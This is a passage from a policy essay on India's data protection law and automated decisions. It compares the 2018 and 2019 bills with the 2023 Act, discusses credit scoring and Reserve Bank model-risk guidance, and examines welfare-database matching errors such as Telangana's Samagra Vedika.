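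Anirudh Burman thought the 2019 bill placed too many demands on both firms and the regulator. In Carnegie Endowment's *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth* (2020), he argued that strengthening consent was unlikely to work, but he also objected to a preventive framework, in which firms must meet obligations before anyone has suffered harm. He argued that the cost would fall on Indian firms, most of which are small, and that the new authority would have a sweeping mandate in a country whose regulators have very little capacity. In *Comments on the White Paper*, Rai had similarly warned the Srikrishna committee that a new authority might do worse with a broad mandate than with a narrow one.

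According to an article in ThePrint, a risk-based approach was already implicit in the 2019 bill, which treated small entities, ordinary firms and "significant" data fiduciaries differently. Risk-based supervision addresses the concern about capacity better than the concern about cost, because a small firm has to obey a general duty whether or not an inspector ever visits. Burman's argument is therefore strong against requiring audits and written assessments from everyone, but much weaker against a ban on calling a borrower's contacts, which costs an honest lender almost nothing.

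Events so far have supported his argument about capacity. The Hindustan Times reported that the Data Protection Board still had no members in mid-November 2026, so it could not decide any complaints. *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary 2026) reports that courts had meanwhile begun referring litigants to it.

Even a fully staffed Board would fall short of the regulator proposed in the 2018 paper. It has some graduated measures, since it can accept a voluntary undertaking from a company, refer a dispute to mediation, issue directions and impose fines. But it takes up cases when it receives a complaint, a breach report or a referral from a government or court, and it has no general power to pick out the riskiest lenders and inspect them. The maximum fine for unlawful use of a contact list would usually be Rs 50 crore (Rs 500 million), and the money would go to the government.

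Relying on complaints is a particular problem for the people Raghavan was concerned about, since most participants in the 2017 field study did not know where to complain. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Reconfiguring data governance* argues that a quasi-judicial Board is not enough by itself and that effective enforcement requires working with affected communities to identify problems. For example, a borrowers' group could tell a regulator about hundreds of similar calls, even if none of the borrowers would have filed a case alone.

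### Provider duties in the bills and the Act

The first obligation in *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018* (2018) was to process data fairly and reasonably, and limits on purpose and collection followed. The 2019 bill kept the fairness duty, which CGAP welcomed as a fiduciary standard. CGAP also saw a legitimate-purpose test in the clause on what people would "reasonably expect".

This was too generous to the bill. Its fairness duty fell short of loyalty, because a lender can treat a borrower fairly without putting her interests first. The other clause let a company use data for the purpose the person had consented to, and also for connected purposes she would reasonably expect. Reasonable expectation therefore added to what consent allowed, whereas in CGAP's test it restricts what a company may do. The bill also still relied on consent as the normal ground for using data, as PRS Legislative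 Research's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* shows.

| | 2018 bill | 2019 bill | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and reasonable processing | General duty | General duty | No general duty |
| Uses beyond the stated purpose | Incidental uses the person would reasonably expect | Connected uses the person would reasonably expect | No equivalent extension |
| Privacy by design | Required | Required | Not required |
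| Impact assessments and audits | Significant data fiduciaries | Significant data fiduciaries | Significant data fiduciaries |
| Data breaches | Report to the regulator, which decides whether people should know | Report to the regulator, which decides whether people should know | Report to the Board and to every affected person |
| Compensation for victims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator | Authority with powers to inspect and issue codes | Authority with powers to inspect and issue codes | Board that decides cases |

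The Act retains duties to keep data accurate and secure and to delete it once it has served its purpose. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* lists these duties among the Bill's main features. The Act's rule on data breaches is stricter than the earlier ones. A company must comply with the Act whatever its contract with the customer says, so it cannot use a consent form to escape the remaining duties.

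For the borrower, the loss of the fairness duty probably matters most. Under either bill, the regulator could have found the calls to her employer unfair regardless of what she had agreed to. Under the Act, the regulator would have to find a defect in her consent, show that the lender did not need the contacts for its stated purpose, or rely on the rights of the people the lender called. Parsheera (2025), in *Awaiting the dawn of data protection regulation in India*, also finds the Act's protections weaker than those in earlier drafts and expects Parliament or the courts to develop the law further.

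Burman's argument about cost supports parts of the shorter list, since fewer general obligations mean less paperwork for small firms. It does not explain why the fairness duty had to be dropped, because that duty required no audit or assessment. The Act also places duties on data principals, who can be fined up to Rs 10,000 for filing false or frivolous complaints. That is twice what the woman in the example borrowed, so she might reasonably hesitate to complain if she was unsure of her case.

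## What the argument means for automated decisions

An automated decision is one that software makes or largely determines. The person affected may learn only the result, such as a refused loan or a stopped pension, whereas a borrower whose lender calls her employer at least learns what the lender did. Consent covers the data people hand over, but the harm may come from what the software infers from that data.

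Suppose a vegetable seller lets a lender see her phone payments, and the lender's software detects that she tops up her phone in small amounts. Among the lender's past customers, 12% of those who did this failed to repay, compared with 6% of the rest. The software therefore lowers her score, although she has never missed a payment and 88% of the customers with the same habit repaid. She agreed to share her own records, but her score fell because of a pattern in other people's records. The software might also combine her payments with data from other sources and infer that she is ill or has left her husband, neither of which she told the lender.

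When the state provides welfare, it might not ask for a person's consent, because the DPDP Act lets public bodies use personal data for benefits without it.

### Credit scores from phone and payment data

Lenders can use AI to score people with little credit history on their utility bills, digital payments, app use and phone habits, according to the law firm AMLEGALS. This can help the people Raghavan was concerned about. In *Financial inclusion and alternative credit scoring* (2020), Shashwat Alok of the Indian School of Business and colleagues studied data from a large online lender in India. They found that the apps on a person's phone, and measures of social ties drawn from call logs, could substitute for a credit bureau's score. Their model predicted that this kind of scoring would let more people without a bureau score get credit, without increasing defaults. Although this was not tested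 in a trial, it is a serious reason not to ban such scoring altogether.

Lenders that the Reserve Bank regulates can no longer get some of that benefit, because its rules bar them from using some of the data the study found useful. In 2022 the bank banned lending apps from reading call logs and contact lists, and it kept the ban in its Digital Lending Directions of May 2025.

The Internet Democracy Project took a harsher view of scoring in *Is the fourth way going far enough?*, its comments on the 2018 bill. It criticised the bill for letting the regulator approve credit scoring as a "reasonable purpose" while giving people no right to object to profiling. It said that promoting access to credit while leaving borrowers open to unlimited profiling was exploitative. This objection and the study's finding could both be right, since a model can widen access overall and still treat some applicants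 badly.

Raghavan called for protecting users from discrimination, and Dvara called for fair and reasonable processing. Both proposals were about customer data in general, so applying them to a credit score requires a further inference.

CGAP's legitimate-purpose test would probably do little for the vegetable seller. Assessing risk is part of making a loan, and the lender can argue that it needs any data that improve its predictions. The test would help a little because it relies on reasonable expectations, and she would expect a lender to look at her income but perhaps not at the games on her phone. The test would help more after the decision, by stopping the lender from selling her score to an employer.

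A duty of care would apply to the credit score itself. The lender would have to check that the records belonged to the applicant, test whether its model wrongly rejected some groups more often than others, and have someone review a disputed refusal. It would not have to approve the loan, and even a careful lender with an accurate model would refuse some people who would have repaid.

Such mistakes are hard to test for because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. CGAP's *Digital Consumer Credit in India*, part of a collaboration with Dvara after Raghavan had left, suggested that supervisors monitor the market regularly, for example by interviewing customers by phone. If supervisors also interviewed rejected applicants, they might find problems that do not show up in a lender's repayment figures.

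### The Reserve Bank's guidance on models

The Reserve Bank has gone further towards such duties than the DPDP Act. On 3 December 2026 it issued guidance on the models that banks, finance companies and credit bureaus use, following a draft in June and a committee report on AI in 2025. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that these firms remain accountable for the results of their models, including models they buy. They should have a model independently validated even if the seller has certified it. Staff should be able to override an AI system or switch it off, and reviews should check whether staff rely on it too readily.

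The Reserve Bank of India's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, defined a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that sets a borrower's interest rate. Lenders were to assess fairness where a model might treat some groups of customers badly, handle complaints about models that affect consumers, and set a higher standard of explainability for models with a significant effect on customers. If a model could not be fully explained, the lender was to add safeguards, such as checking its outputs before using them.

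One sentence in the draft went further and prohibited lenders from using "any model that harms consumer". Taken literally, this would rule out almost all credit scoring, since every model leads lenders to turn down some people who would have repaid. The Reserve Bank presumably meant avoidable or unfair harm, which would make the rule close to a duty of care.

The Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, had taken a similar position on accountability in August. Raj (2026), in *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*, reports him telling bankers that a bank, not the algorithm, would ultimately answer for its decisions. Malhotra also wanted banks to use AI. TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reports his argument that AI can approve loans for people whom human lenders would have refused.

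This approach is close to the provider accountability Raghavan argued for, because a lender cannot use the borrower's consent to escape responsibility. But the guidance works mainly through lenders' boards and the Reserve Bank's supervision. The draft required models to be explainable "to the extent required for the business process", so a lender's risk team might understand a refusal that the vegetable seller did not. DSCI (2026), an industry body for data protection, says the draft also required lenders to tell customers when AI drives a financial decision. The seller would then know that AI was involved, but not that her phone top-ups had counted against her.

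### Soft law in welfare systems

In welfare, the person affected often has no supervisor comparable to the Reserve Bank. Raghavan takes up this problem in her research on India's direct benefit transfer system. She observes in *The role of soft law in the digital state* (2024) that executive bodies such as the Prime Minister's Office created the system by instruction, without an overarching statute. Officials still run it largely through soft law, meaning circulars, manuals, guidelines and frequently asked questions.

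These documents bind officials internally but generally give citizens no rights that a court will enforce. If a manual requires officials to answer a complaint within 30 days and they don't, the complainant may have little recourse in court. Still, these documents may be the only public account of how a system reaches decisions or handles complaints.

Raghavan also found that officials often revise these documents to fit changes in the technology. For example, if a software update altered how closely two names had to match, officials might rewrite the manual to suit it, changing the rules for claimants without any debate in Parliament. She traces this partly to governments' habit of treating technology as a tool they can buy under contract and leave to administrators.

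Her comparisons show that the problem extends beyond India. In Britain, social security legislation sets the conditions for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but contains little about the digital system through which people claim it. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to score welfare recipients on how likely they were to commit fraud. SyRI had a basis in secondary legislation, but a court found that legislation inadequate, and the government stopped using the system.

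Both countries had given their systems more of a legal basis than India gave direct benefit transfer. SyRI was still used, but its legal basis gave its challengers specific legislation to attack. Some Indian benefits also rest on statute, such as subsidised food under the National Food Security Act of 2013, so a recipient may be able to sue over the food even if she cannot enforce the manual.

Indian courts can also hold officials to their own published standards in some cases. In 1979, in a dispute over a restaurant contract at Bombay airport, the Supreme Court held that a public body must follow the standards it announces. This weakens Raghavan's point about enforcement only slightly, because a claimant has to find the standards, prove that officials departed from them and bring a case.

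Raghavan accepts that soft law meets a need, since digital systems change in ways that legislators cannot define in advance. One way to apply her argument would be to put the claimant's rights to notice, reasons and an appeal in a statute and leave the technical details to manuals.

### A wrong match in Telangana

The state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to merge government records and judge who qualifies for welfare. In January 2024 Al Jazeera reported that people had lost benefits after the system wrongly recorded them as owning assets such as cars. Amnesty International then tried to audit the software.

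The records come from separate databases, such as those for pensions, land, electricity, ration cards and vehicles. A name may be spelled differently in each, so the state cannot rely on finding identical entries. It uses "entity resolution" software from Posidex Technologies to estimate which records belong to the same person.

According to Amnesty, such software generally starts by cleaning the records and grouping those that might match. The grouping is essential because the state had more than 380 million records, and comparing every possible pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. The software then scores the remaining pairs on details such as name, address and date of birth, and combines the records it classes as belonging to one person into a single profile.

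Software that accepts weak matches will record some people as owning property that belongs to others, while stricter matching will miss real owners. Even a low error rate can hurt many people when most claimants are honest. Suppose the state checks a million applicants, 2% of whom own a car. Software that finds 90% of the owners and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else would flag 27,800 people, of whom 9,800, or about 35%, have no car. A crude estimate of the money saved would count all 27,800 refusals as successes. The India Forum (2026) similarly criticizes welfare databases, arguing that claims of efficiency seldom include the harm to people.

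Suppose one of the 9,800 is a widow applying for subsidised food. The software wrongly links her late husband to a car whose owner had a similar name, and the department turns her down. Consent could not have protected her, because she would have agreed to almost any check to get the food, and the mistake involved another man's record. The legitimate-purpose test would not have helped much either, because checking whether applicants qualify is a legitimate purpose. A duty of care would have helped if it required an official to visit her before the department refused the application.

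The widow first needs an explanation. The department made the decision, but Posidex owns the software, and Amnesty says public agencies have used this as an excuse to refuse requests under the Right to Information Act. Amnesty could not complete its own audit because it could not access the software. But the widow only needs to know which car the department thinks her husband owned, and the department can tell her that without revealing the code or any trade secret.

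The mistake is hard to correct because both original records may be accurate and only the link between them false. The DPDP Act gives people a right to correct data whose use they consented to, so a department that relied on the exception for benefits might say the right did not apply. The Act also requires organisations to ensure that data are accurate if they are likely to use them to make a decision about someone. That duty should cover the false link, but not before May 2027. The department would also have to stop the software from restoring the link the next time it ran.

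It is not clear that anyone has to compensate her. The Act provides no compensation, and she has no contract with Posidex. Raghavan did not propose a liability rule in her 2024 post, but she has since begun researching liability.

Under the principle of provider accountability, the department would have to pay here, because it chose the software and acted on the result. It could then try to recover the money from Posidex under their contract. The Reserve Bank already expects banks to take responsibility for models they buy from others, and it is hard to see why a welfare department should be held to a lower standard.

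### The missing right and the alternatives

European law gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The DPDP Act has no equivalent. The advocate Paras Sharma notes in *The Ghost in the Administrative Machine* that the Act gives no right to an explanation either. The rules under the Act require significant data fiduciaries to check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights, but an individual cannot use this requirement to challenge a particular decision.

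The European right also has weaknesses. A company may make a solely automated decision if the person explicitly consents, so the right partly depends on consent, which Raghavan distrusts. The person can still ask for human review. If an official approves a long list of refusals without looking at them, the decisions may also appear not to be solely automated. Copying the European right into Indian law would help the widow only if the official had to examine her case.

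Divij Joshi's *Automated Administration* argues that data protection law is not enough to govern automated decisions by the state, and that administrative law, with its long-standing rules against arbitrary and unfair official action, should apply too. Tax cases offer some support for this view. After the government introduced "faceless" assessments in 2019, taxpayers complained to several High Courts that officials had decided their cases without a hearing, and the Delhi High Court set some of the assessments aside.

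Unlike most taxpayers with a large bill, though, many people on welfare cannot find a lawyer. Joshi's other examples show that a system can affect many people before a court rules on it. A petition in the Telangana High Court claimed that software for removing duplicate voters had led to the deletion of almost 2.7 million names in that state alone.

Sharma worries that judges will be unable to tell whether an algorithm's decision was reasonable, because they cannot follow its logic. He wants courts to require a plain explanation of each decision, an assessment of the system's effects before the state uses it, and a named official who can overrule it. Once a claimant showed an unexplained denial or a pattern of exclusion, the state would have to prove that its system had worked properly.

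The difficulty of understanding the software's logic matters less in the widow's case than Sharma suggests, because a judge does not have to understand entity resolution to see that her husband never owned a car. It matters more where software predicts fraud, as SyRI did, because there may be no single fact to disprove.

Rules for particular sectors can work faster than court cases. The Reserve Bank can act against a lender without waiting for a borrower to sue, and Sharma points to legislation in Karnataka that requires delivery and taxi platforms to disclose the main factors that determine gig workers' jobs and earnings. A welfare department could similarly tell people it turns down the main factors behind its decision. Until a law requires this, the widow has to rely on the goodwill of officials or find a lawyer. Sharma's shift in the burden of proof would help her only once she was in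 court.
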